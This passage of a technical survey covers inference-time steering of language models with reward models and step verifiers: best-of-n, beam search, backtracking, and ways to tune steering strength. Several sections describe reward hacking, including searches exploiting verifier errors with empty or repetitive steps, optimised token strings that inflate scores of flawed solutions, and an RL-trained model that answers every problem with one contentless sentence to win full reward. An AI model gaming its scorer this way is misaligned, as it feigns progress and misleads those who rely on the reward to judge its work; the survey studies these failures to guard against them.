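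Tree search suits short texts with a property that shows early, if enough compute is available for the search. Tokenwise steering can require the least compute when one scorer call rates every token, and it suits bans and other rules that can be checked on the prefix. If each candidate needs a separate call, compute rises quickly. When Wang and colleagues doubled the candidates per token for ARGS from 10 to 20, the time per reply rose from 29.5 to 54.7 seconds, and the average reward fell from 3.23 to 3.20.

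| | Best-of-n | Blockwise selection | Tokenwise steering | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Latency** | Nothing appears until all answers are complete, but they can run in parallel | One block at a time | One token at a time, plus the scorer's delay | Long delay before each token |
| **Sample cost** | n complete answers | K candidates per block, about the same as K complete answers | One answer, plus one or more scorer calls per token | Dozens of model and scorer calls per token |
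| **Training needed** | Terminal scorer only | Prefix scorer | Prefix scorer, or a terminal scorer that proves usable on prefixes | Value network, which PPO provides as a by-product |
| **Ability to revise** | Can reject a whole answer but cannot repair part of one | Can reject a block before accepting it, but not afterwards | None after choosing a token | Can explore and abandon continuations, but keeps each chosen token |
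| **Exposure to error** | Terminal scorer's errors, with more chances to find them as n grows | Terminal and estimation errors at each block | Terminal and estimation errors at each token, with some restraint from the base model's probabilities | Terminal and estimation errors across many explored prefixes, with some dilution from averaging |

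## Searching with step-by-step verifiers in mathematics

Gaming is easier to detect in mathematics than in chat or summarisation because a program can check the final answer, so researchers don't need a second model to stand in for human judgement. The check can pass a solution with faulty reasoning, but it is independent of the scorer that steered the text. A running discriminator can score mathematical solutions one step at a time.

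### Step-level beam search and its scorers

Step-level beam search extends several partial solutions in parallel. The base model writes $K$ candidates for the first step, a scorer rates them, and the program keeps the best $b$. The base model then writes $K/b$ versions of the next step for each of these, giving $K$ candidates again. This repeats until $b$ solutions are complete. With $K = 64$ and $b = 8$, the program discards 56 of 64 partial solutions after every step. Blockwise selection is the special case $b = 1$, with steps as the blocks. Because beam search ranks all candidates together, all eight final solutions can descend from the same first step, whereas eight runs of blockwise selection would produce their solutions independently.

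The scorer is usually a process reward model, which estimates whether a step is correct, or an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that the base model will reach the correct final answer from the prefix. The latter is a value function with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The two models can score the same step differently. Suppose the problem is to add the numbers from 1 to 100. The step "1 + 2 = 3" is correct, but a model that continues this way has 98 more additions where it could make a mistake. Pairing the first number with the last is also correct and much more likely to lead to the answer.

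In practice, a scorer's name is a poor guide to what it measures. People labelled the individual steps in PRM800K, a widely used training set with 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions, according to *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Human labelling on this scale is expensive, so developers of other training sets generate the labels automatically, by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and checking the answers. A scorer trained on these automatic labels estimates a value, even if its developers call it a process reward model.

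Many process reward models are classifiers that return a number for each step. Others write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict, and their score is the probability of the word "correct". Khalifa and colleagues trained scorers of this second kind using only about 8,000 step labels. On 100 competition problems with a small Llama base model, their 1.5-billion-parameter scorer guided beam search better than a classifier built from the same model and trained on all of PRM800K. But the written checks are typically thousands of tokens long, so scoring a step can take far more compute than writing it.

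### A lead with one solution, a deficit with 32

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found that beam search does well when it returns few solutions and badly when it returns many. Their base models were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on training problems. They tested on GSM8K and 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained outcome value models on 50 solutions to each GsM8K problem or 100 to each MATH problem, labelled by the final answer, and process reward models on Math-Shepherd, a public set of automatic step labels. In two further settings, they left Level 4 or Level 5 out of the training data and tested on the missing level.

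They compared $b$ solutions from beam search with $b$ solutions sampled independently from the base model, keeping $K/b$ at 8. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage beam search gained or lost with DeepSeekMath 7B.

| MATH problems | Outcome, 1 solution | Outcome, 32 solutions | Process, 1 solution | Process, 32 solutions |
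|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The same reversal occurred on GSM8K, on a smaller scale. Search with a process reward model led independent sampling by more than 20 points with one solution, but was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, independent sampling overtook the outcome value models at only 4 solutions.

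Yu and colleagues conclude that the deficit grows with difficulty. This holds for the outcome value model, but the process reward model did worst on Levels 3 and 4. The table also doesn't show that outcome value models are better scorers, because the two types worked with base models trained on different data, and the researchers found Math-Shepherd noisy, with some labels missing.

The comparison favors beam search, which writes eight candidates for every step it keeps and so generates roughly eight times as many tokens per finished solution as independent sampling. This extra computation accounts for part of beam search's lead when each method produces one solution. With the computation beam search uses for 32 solutions, independent sampling could have produced about 256, and its coverage would have been even higher.

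Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is right, penalises any method that reduces variety. If each independent solution to a problem has a 10% chance of being right, 32 of them will include a right one 97% of the time. Now suppose a search raises the chance for each solution to 50%, but all 32 share an opening and succeed or fail together. Coverage is then only 50%, although the average solution is five times as likely to be right. The search would be better for someone who submits a single answer, but independent sampling would be better for someone with a proof checker that can test all 32. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured coverage and not the accuracy of a final choice, and point out that coverage is the upper limit on that accuracy.

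They also investigated where the searches failed, using outcome value models with $K = 64$ and $b = 8$. They called a partial solution valid if the base model reached the right answer in any of several attempts to finish it (4 for GSM8K, 16 for MATH). A failed search counted as a generation failure if at some step none of the 64 candidates was valid, and as a selection failure if valid candidates existed but the program kept none of them. Selection accounted for 77 to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the test set.

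This figure probably overstates how often the verifier ranked candidates wrongly. On a very hard problem, all 64 candidates might be equally good, with each attempt to finish one having a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. No ranking of them could then be wrong. Yet with 16 attempts per candidate, the test would record a selection failure about 52% of the time, because at least one attempt would succeed among the 56 discarded candidates and none would succeed among the 8 kept.

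A verifier can also misrank candidates without being gamed. If it scored them at random, it would discard valid ones, but the search would have no consistent error to exploit. The result closest to gaming comes from raising $K$ while keeping $b$ at 8. A larger pool gives the search higher scores to choose from, but coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. In an analysis of the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates, larger pools contained a valid first step for more problems, but the verifier's success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or declined.

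A small change to the selection suggests that the verifier's scores for prefixes were of little use. Instead of taking the top eight candidates, the program drew the survivors at random, with a temperature setting that controlled how strongly it favoured high scores. The scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so at the highest temperature, 10, the best candidate was only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as the worst. This almost random choice kept a valid candidate more often than taking the top eight did, by 6 percentage points on MATH and 11 on the levels missing from training. Either the scores carried little useful information or the top eight were so alike that they tended to fail together.

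In the other change, the base model finished each candidate once and the same verifier scored the finished solution instead of the prefix. This kept a valid candidate more often in all four settings, by 1.7 to 6 points, even though a single ending is a noisy guide to a prefix. The prefix scores must therefore have contained substantial estimation error. Yu and colleagues measured both changes at individual selection steps and did not report how they affect a complete search.

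### Solutions that exploit the verifier

The accuracy of a single submitted answer is a better test of gaming, because lost variety then matters only if it leads to wrong answers. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used this measure with a PaLM 2 model on 500 MATH problems. After each step, the verifier estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer. Both beam search and best-of-n added up the verifier's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and submitted the answer with the highest total.

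Beam search clearly outperformed best-of-n when the program could generate only a few solutions. As the limit rose towards 256, the lead shrank, and beam search often did worse than best-of-n. Another version of beam search wrote up to three further steps after each candidate step and used the verifier's score there to judge the candidate. This should give better estimates if the verifier is accurate, but with the same total compute, this version generally did worse than the other methods.

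The selected solutions offer more direct evidence of gaming. Some ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues conclude that the search was probably exploiting errors in the verifier. The repetition fits their scoring rule, which used the verifier's score after the last step as the score for the whole solution. Under that rule, adding an empty step improves a solution's score whenever it raises the last score. But these are individual examples, and Snell and colleagues do not report how common they were. Looking ahead may also have performed poorly because each solution took up to four times as much computation, so the search could generate fewer of them.

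Snell and colleagues also sorted the problems into five groups by how often the base model solved them. On the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest group no method made much progress. They argue that the verifier already scores most solutions to easy problems correctly, so stronger search mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder problems, the base model seldom writes a correct solution on its own, so the verifier's guidance is more useful.

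This looks like the opposite of Yu and colleagues' finding that search falls furthest behind on hard problems. Much of the difference comes from how the studies measured performance. On an easy problem, most independent solutions agree on the right answer, so adding up their scores usually picks it and search has little to gain. Coverage is also close to its maximum, so beam search can't fall far behind on that measure. On a hard problem, a single correct solution among 32 counts fully towards coverage, but a program that submits one answer may not pick it. The studies also used different verifiers, which may explain some of the difference.

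A designer could use beam search only on problems that seem hard. When Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each difficulty group, they did nearly as well with 16 solutions as best-of-n did with 64. This comparison excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, for which they drew 2,048 solutions per problem. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that the best method depends heavily on the base model and the process reward model as well as on difficulty. A search setup that works with one verifier therefore needs retesting with another.

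Verifiers trained on human step labels can still be gamed. Snell and colleagues first trained a verifier on the human labels in PRM800K and found that even best-of-n could easily exploit it. They suspect this happened because GPT-4 wrote the dataset's solutions, while their verifier had to score solutions from PaLM 2. They then switched to automatic labels on PaLM 2's solutions.

### What process reward models miss

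Newer process reward models still miss some errors in reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) edited thousands of solutions and measured how two models' scores changed. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates the chance of success after each step, and the researchers used its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, so they used its lowest score for any step.

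Rephrasing a solution or changing its length without changing the mathematics barely affected the average score, lowering it by at most 0.04. Changes to the logic should have lowered it sharply, but the effect depended on the model and the kind of error.

| Change to the problem or solution | Qwen: average change | Skywork: average change |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the question changed, solution unchanged | −0.85 | −0.45 |
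| Unsupported assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Qwen heavily penalised most of the added assumptions but missed a substantial minority, while Skywork missed most of them. The results for unrelated questions are contradictory. According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, and Qwen largely failed to detect it, but the averages in the table suggest the opposite.

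Some of Skywork's apparent failures may be reasonable. One example inserts the phrase "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" into an otherwise unchanged solution. This is bad reasoning, but if the later steps never use the assumption, the final answer is as likely to be right as before, so a scorer that predicts whether the answer is right should not lower its estimate much. Failing to penalize a solution paired with the wrong question is harder to excuse, because the answer is then almost certainly wrong. A designer who cares about valid reasoning needs a scorer trained to judge it, and not every model labeled a "process reward model" is trained that way.

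Tiwari and colleagues also used optimisation to find short token strings that raised the scores of flawed solutions. These strings worked well on a small Skywork model and much less well on the two larger ones.

Their most striking result comes from training rather than decoding. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. The paper's summary reports rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which makes no mathematical claim and so contains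 no wrong step for the scorer to detect.

To find out what the Skywork scorer had rewarded, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing their content. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. They therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style. Accuracy barely moved, so the remaining 57% reflects content that scores highly but seldom leads to the right answer.

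The small model could solve almost none of these problems at the start, so the experiment could hardly have shown a large fall in accuracy. It mainly shows rewards rising without any improvement. Decoding with fixed weights would also produce the one-line answer much less often, because no training would reinforce the habit. But the scorer would still have the same weakness. If a search ranks partial solutions by their lowest step score, a step that attempts a calculation might reduce that score, but an empty step never does. The repetitive steps that Snell and colleagues found suggest that search can find similar weaknesses without training.

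### How small errors compound

Beam search makes a long series of selections, and one mistake can discard every valid partial solution. If each selection keeps a valid partial solution 95% of the time and the failures are independent, a valid one remains after 20 selections only 36% of the time.

A subtler version of this problem occurs when steering draws each token at random and uses the scores to adjust the probabilities. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) analyse it in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* using texts made of the letters a, b and c. The base model chooses each letter with equal probability, and a finished text is acceptable if it contains no c. The scorer gives each prefix's exact chance of success, except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by a small fraction.

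Suppose this fraction is 10%. At each position, a and b should be equally likely, but the scorer raises the probability of a to 52.4%, which is 1.048 times the correct value. These factors multiply, so a text of 100 a's becomes about 105 times as probable as it should be, although no single score is wrong by more than 10%. Every finished text is still acceptable, so the harm here is a loss of variety. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance from the correct distribution grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until the two distributions barely overlap.

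Exact values avoid this because the fractions in Bayes' rule cancel from one token to the next. They cancel only if each prefix's score equals the weighted average of the scores one token later, and separately trained scorers rarely meet this condition. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not build up in scorers that meet it, even if the scores are somewhat wrong. They suggest that this explains earlier findings that scores derived from a fine-tuned model's token probabilities guide decoding better than a separately trained value function.

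Beam search can fail even when it knows the exact average reward for every prefix. Suppose the base model writes 20 random bits. If the first bit is 1, the reward is 1/512 whatever follows. If the first bit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore 1/512 after an opening 1 and 1/1,024 after an opening 0. A beam search that keeps eight prefixes still has both openings after three bits. After four bits, eight of the sixteen possible prefixes begin with 1, and the search keeps only those because their average reward is higher. It ends with a reward of 1/512. A method that draws texts in proportion to the base model's probability times the reward would start with 0 a third of the time, and those texts would all have a reward of 1.

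This happens because the values are calculated as if the base model will finish the text unaided, as in Rashid and colleagues' counterexample to Controlled Decoding.

This failure occurs only when rewards can fall between 0 and 1, so it does not directly explain the results in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. There, an exact value above zero means at least one ending is correct. The best next token always has a value at least as high as the prefix, so a search that considered every token would follow positive values to a right answer. When beam search fails on a problem that the base model can solve, either the verifier's estimates were wrong or the base model did not propose a suitable next step.

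### Sampling with backtracking

A scorer that recognises a mistake too late can still be useful if the program can backtrack. Rohatgi and colleagues consider the extreme case of a scorer that always returns the correct value of the prefix without its last token. All candidates for the next token then get the same score, so ordinary tokenwise steering has no effect. But once another token has been added, the score reflects whether that choice was bad.

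Their method, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), uses this information. It treats decoding as a random walk through all possible prefixes. From a prefix $x$, the program can add a token $z$ or delete the last one, with probabilities in proportion to these weights:

$$\text{add } z:\ \pi_0(z \mid x)\,\hat V(x, z) \qquad\qquad \text{go back}:\ \hat V(x)$$

Here $\hat V$ is the scorer's estimate. Before each move, the program also has a 50% chance of staying where it is. The proof relies on this to ensure that the walk settles into a stable distribution. If the estimates are exact, the weights for all possible next tokens sum to $V(x)$, so the walk is equally likely to go forwards or back. If the scorer overrated the prefix, the weight for going back is larger than that sum, so the program is more likely to go back than forwards.

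In the invented choice between tokens A and B, the scorer rated A at 0.9 although only 10% of texts beginning with A succeed. Tokenwise steering chose A 86% of the time and could not undo that choice. If the scores after A are accurate again and average 0.1, a program using VGB would choose A just as often but then go back 90% of the time. If a reliable test also sets the scores of finished texts, the excess choices of A and the frequent backtracking cancel exactly. All the finished texts then succeed, and 60% of them begin with B, as Bayes' rule requires.

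The main guarantee applies when the final score is exact and every estimate for an unfinished text is within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the true value. The finished texts then come as close to the target distribution as the designer wants, and the number of moves grows roughly as $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ for texts of $H$ tokens or steps. A walk may stop at an unfinished text and need repeating, which raises the total to about $H^3$, but a modified version brings it back to $H^2$. By comparison, drawing whole texts and rejecting the bad ones can take exponentially many draws in $H$.

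The assumption about errors is demanding. If a hopeless prefix has a true value of 0.001 and the scorer rates it at 0.9, the scorer is off by a factor of 900. The fourth power of 900 is more than 600 billion, so the bound gives no useful limit on the running time. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for errors that are small only on average and for systems without an exact final score. It ensures that most good answers keep a reasonable share of their proper probability. But the average must be over text from the target distribution, and training on the base model's text controls the error only on that text. They show that small average errors on the base model's text are not enough for any method.

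Backtracking corrects estimation error in the prefix scores but not errors in the terminal scorer. It therefore suits tasks with an unreliable prefix scorer and a reliable final test, such as mathematics with a proof checker or programming with thorough tests.

The experiments used simpler tasks. With trained scorers on the a, b and c texts, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution than tokenwise steering, and its advantage grew with length. In another artificial task, where the values at many positions were very hard to learn, VGB found successful texts in less time. A small language model also had to complete sequences of brackets so that every bracket closed properly. Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with blockwise methods at several block lengths and numbers of candidates, and none of these methods was both more accurate and more varied than VGB.

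Two tests used Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small pre-trained model. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a Python function, and VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths by about a quarter compared with tokenwise steering. The types of objects in the test cases and the share of distinct ones were about the same for both methods. In the second, the model wrote 32-token sentences without the letter "e". The scorer was a program that checked each prefix for the letter, so it needed no training. GPT-4o-mini rated the sentences from VGB more coherent across a wide range of settings, probably because the program could accept an opening that had no natural continuation without an "e".

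Most of these gains required more computation. The proofs assume a fixed number of moves, but the program stopped as soon as it reached a finished text, so the guarantees do not strictly apply to the version tested. None of the experiments involved mathematics problems. A fair trial on such problems would give VGB, beam search and best-of-n the same verifier and the same number of generated tokens, and compare the accuracy of their final answers.

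## Choosing how strongly to steer

Steering strength is the number of samples in best-of-n and the weight on the score in tokenwise steering. If it is too low, the output improves less than the scorer would allow, while too high a setting favors outputs that the scorer overrates. No formula gives the best value in advance, because that value depends on the base model, the scorer and the task. But theory narrows the range of values to try, and some methods make a poor choice less harmful.

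### How often quality can turn

Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at rank $u$, where rank is again the share of the base model's output that scores lower. Weighting $Q$ by the density of the winner's rank gives the average quality of the best of $n$ draws:

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, this average depends more and more on the top of the ranking. At $n = 64$, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1%.

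In their turning-point theorem, Khalaf and colleagues prove that $V$ turns at most once, which leaves four possible patterns. The proof relies mainly on the assumption that if answer A outscores answer B, steering more strongly always raises A's probability relative to B's. Best-of-n meets this condition. The proof also treats scores as continuous, so ties don't occur, and assumes that true quality is bounded.

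| As strength increases, true quality | Name in the paper | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Monotonic improvement | As strong as the budget allows |
| Rises, then falls | Reward hacking | The peak |
| Falls, then rises | Reward grokking | No steering or the strongest affordable setting, whichever tests better |
| Falls throughout | Immediate decline | No steering |

The first pattern occurs when the scorer ranks answers correctly all the way to the top.

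However, the assumption about true quality is too weak. The function $Q(u) = 1 + u - 2u^{10} + 2u^{100}$ is bounded and positive, but its average is 1.34 for one draw, 1.37 for two, 0.93 for 30 and 1.84 for 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof uses a rule that limits how often the average of a fixed function can change sign, but the function in the proof changes with the strength.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that closes this gap for best-of-n. They show that $V$ can't have more turning points than $Q$. If quality rises with rank up to some point and falls beyond it, $V$ has a single peak, which may lie at $n = 1$. Their argument starts from the gain that one more draw brings:

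$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

An extra draw changes the result only if it scores higher than the current best. The factor $u^n$ is the chance that the first $n$ draws all rank below $u$, and $1-u$ is the chance that the new one ranks above it. Their product is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$. For a tenth draw, $n = 9$ and the peak is at $u = 0.9$, so whether the draw helps depends mostly on whether quality rises or falls with score around the 90th percentile.

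The effect of stronger steering also depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues analyse the case where errors are independent of quality and quality has an upper limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, quality keeps rising towards that limit as steering strengthens. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, quality levels off. With still heavier tails, quality eventually returns to the base model's average, because a large error becomes the most likely explanation for an extreme score. In simulations with up to 512 samples, quality rose and then fell when errors had very heavy tails. Scores that tracked quality more closely delayed and softened the fall but did not prevent it.

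Real scorers showed fewer failures. The researchers examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all involving MBPP+, a set of Python programming tasks. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and fell 5.9 percentage points by 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, accuracy fell from the start, by 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 points respectively.

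Testing with a pool of 32 answers can't rule out problems at larger $n$. If a scorer fails only on the top-scoring 0.1% of answers, the fault can lower accuracy by at most 3 points at 32 samples, but by up to 63 points at 1,000.

### Finding the peak with labelled answers

Khalaf and colleagues turn their theorem into a tuning procedure called HedgeTune. A team first collects answers that have both a proxy score and a true score, then converts the proxy scores to ranks. The program searches for the strength at which a small increase would leave average true quality unchanged. For best-of-n, this is the $n$ that solves

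$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \log u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

rounded to a whole number. The left side is the slope of $V$. The slope is also zero at a minimum, so if quality falls and then rises, the equation picks out the worst setting. A team should therefore look at the whole curve.

The same labels are enough to draw that curve. Suppose a prompt has $K$ labelled answers, sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, with true qualities $r_1, \dots, r_K$. Gui and colleagues give the average result of picking the best of $n$ from this pool:

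$$\hat V(n) = \sum_{j=n}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{K}{n}}\, r_j$$

The fraction is the chance that answer $j$ has the highest score among $n$ answers drawn from the pool. If only the second-highest-scoring of four answers is correct, the success rates for $n = 1$ to $4$ are 25%, 33%, 25% and 0%. Averaging these rates over many prompts shows the $n$ at which quality peaks, but only for $n$ up to the pool size.

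Getting the true scores is the expensive part. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, or a reward model that is too expensive to run on every request, since the team needs to calibrate only once. Answer keys can provide the scores for mathematics, and thorough test suites can provide them for programming. For helpfulness or tone, a team may need people to rate a sample of outputs.

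Rating only the answers that the classifier would select can reduce the number of labels needed. Comparing $n = 1, 4, 16$ and $64$ on 200 prompts takes at most 800 ratings. With pass-or-fail labels, each success rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large fall in the success rate but not to find the exact $n$ where it peaks.

The setting that does best on the labelled prompts will do so partly by luck, so the team should test it on other prompts. Gui and colleagues did this by splitting each task in half. If the top-ranked answers in one half were worse than average, they used that half to choose a limit on $n$ and tested the limit on the other half. Compared with always using 32 samples, this raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points across the 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six where the top-ranked answers were worse than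 average. A simpler measure, how often the scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one, predicted almost as well where a limit would help.

Calibration also has to use the deployed system's input format. Gui and colleagues used the Tulu reward model to score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 64 samples, with no clear fall afterwards, when the input included both the question and the answer. With the answer alone, it peaked at 4 samples and had dropped 6 points by 256. Accuracy did not clearly fall when they masked the question but kept the usual chat format, so the missing question alone does not explain the drop.

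### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n reduces the damage from a single overrated answer. The program draws $n$ answers, scores them and picks answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At $\lambda = 5$, the program picks them with probabilities of 2%, 9%, 24% and 65%. At $\lambda = 0$, it ignores the scores, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches plain best-of-n.

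If $\lambda$ stays fixed, drawing more answers (increasing $n$) brings the output closer to the exact distribution $\pi_\lambda$, and the optimization pressure on the scorer levels off. In the invented case where one answer in 100 fools the scorer, expected quality at $\lambda = 10$ settles at 0.82 as $n$ grows, while plain best-of-n drops to 0.36 by 100 answers.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested soft selection with a deliberately broken scorer. They had a language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, treated a reward model's ratings as the truth, and created the broken scorer by reversing the scores at the top of the range. They measured quality as the chance that the selected summary was at least 10% better than a random one. Even when only the top 5% of scores were reversed, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ beat best-of-n by about 10% from roughly 50 samples onwards.

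A more realistic test used small scorers trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs labelled by a larger reward model. In half of the setups, a quarter of the labels were corrupted. Each scorer ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell under best-of-n, soft selection reached the same peak and then stayed almost flat. With some scorers, quality fell from the first extra sample, so the best choice was not to steer. With others, it fell or stayed flat before rising at large $n$. Corrupted labels made the rise and fall more pronounced. The scores treated as true again came from a model, not from people.

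Soft selection thus mainly protects against choosing too large an $n$. It did not beat a well-chosen $n$, and it adds a second setting to tune. The single-turn guarantee doesn't cover it, and Khalaf and colleagues report numerical instability when using HedgeTune to find $\lambda$. Selection can also be too soft. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied the method to 75 candidate robot actions. The unsteered system completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised that by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but the softest setting lost most of that gain.

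Best-of-Poisson, also from Khalaf and colleagues, has only one setting, $\mu$. The program draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, generates that many answers and returns the highest-scoring one. All of them rank below $u$ with probability $u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$, and differentiating this gives the density of the winner's rank:

$$(\mu u + 1)\, e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

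Best-of-Poisson is very close to $\pi_\lambda$ if the scorer's output is the rank itself. For the same average score, its KL divergence from the base model exceeds the minimum possible by at most 0.007 nats. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) lists it, along with best-of-n and soft best-of-n, among practical approximations of $\pi_\lambda$ that need only samples and their scores.

Best-of-Poisson has only a small practical advantage over best-of-n, since the best of 10 is already within about 0.005 nats of the minimum. It is more useful at low strengths, because its average number of samples doesn't have to be a whole number. It offers no special protection against gaming, and in the experiments true quality rose and fell in much the same way under both methods.

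### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that best-of-n makes one number do two jobs. A larger $n$ gives the program more chances to find a good answer, but it also increases the pressure on the scorer. Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base model's text and $R$ the highest possible score. For a better distribution $\pi$ that the designer would like to match, let

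$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

This is the average factor by which $\pi$ raises the probability of the texts it produces. Once $n$ is large enough, the shortfall of best-of-n in true quality is at most of the order

$$\frac{R\, C(\pi) \log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term shrinks as good answers become more likely to appear among the samples. The second grows as the search reaches rarer answers, where the scorer may be badly wrong. The bound leaves out constants, so a designer can't calculate the best $n$ from it. But Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows with $\sqrt{n}$. They also construct cases where no choice of $n$ brings the shortfall below about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while their method achieves about $\varepsilon$. For an error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, those shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring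 constants.

The method gives each text the probability

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\, \max\left\{0,\ \frac{s(y) - \eta}{\gamma}\right\}$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets the degree of caution, and $\eta$ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. Texts that score below the cut-off are never chosen. Above it, the boost grows linearly with the score, whereas $\pi_\lambda$ boosts texts exponentially. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\gamma = 0.1$, no text becomes more than 11 times as probable. With the matching strength of $\lambda = 10$, exponential weighting can multiply a rare text's probability by up to about 22,000.

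The program draws $n$ answers and finds the cut-off at which their weights average one. For four answers scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with $\gamma = 0.2$, the cut-off is 0.33 and the weights are 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33. The program then goes through a fresh batch of answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it draws one more answer and returns that without any selection. With these weights, an answer scoring 0.8 is seven times as likely to be accepted as one scoring 0.4. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.05 would give all the weight to the top score.

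For a fixed $\gamma$, average quality has a floor that holds for all sufficiently large $n$. Drawing more answers can still lower average quality, but not below this floor. The designer tunes only $\gamma$ and draws as many answers as the budget allows.

The experiments used Phi-3-Mini as the base model and compared this method with the best of 8,192 answers. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model alone.

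| Scorer | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: pessimistic | MATH: best-of-n | MATH: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The margins of error were about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 on MATH, so the difference is clear only for the weakest scorer on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues also chose the best $\gamma$ for each case but kept $n$ at 8,192, which puts best-of-n at a disadvantage. They suspect that the gaps are small because these answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n does nearly as well as possible in that case.

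Two papers from 2026 question how much pessimism a designer needs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* measures performance by win rate and finds that best-of-n is optimal with the right $n$. It also proposes a regularised version that avoids gaming as $n$ grows. *Best-of-Tails* argues that the right amount of pessimism depends on the distribution of scores. When few scores are extreme, heavy pessimism makes the program miss better answers.

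Gui and colleagues give a reason to doubt that scores alone can determine how strongly to steer. They found that the spread of the top scores was a poor guide to which scorers needed a limit on $n$, because a high score can come from either quality or error. They did not test *Best-of-Tails*, which uses the scores in a more elaborate way.

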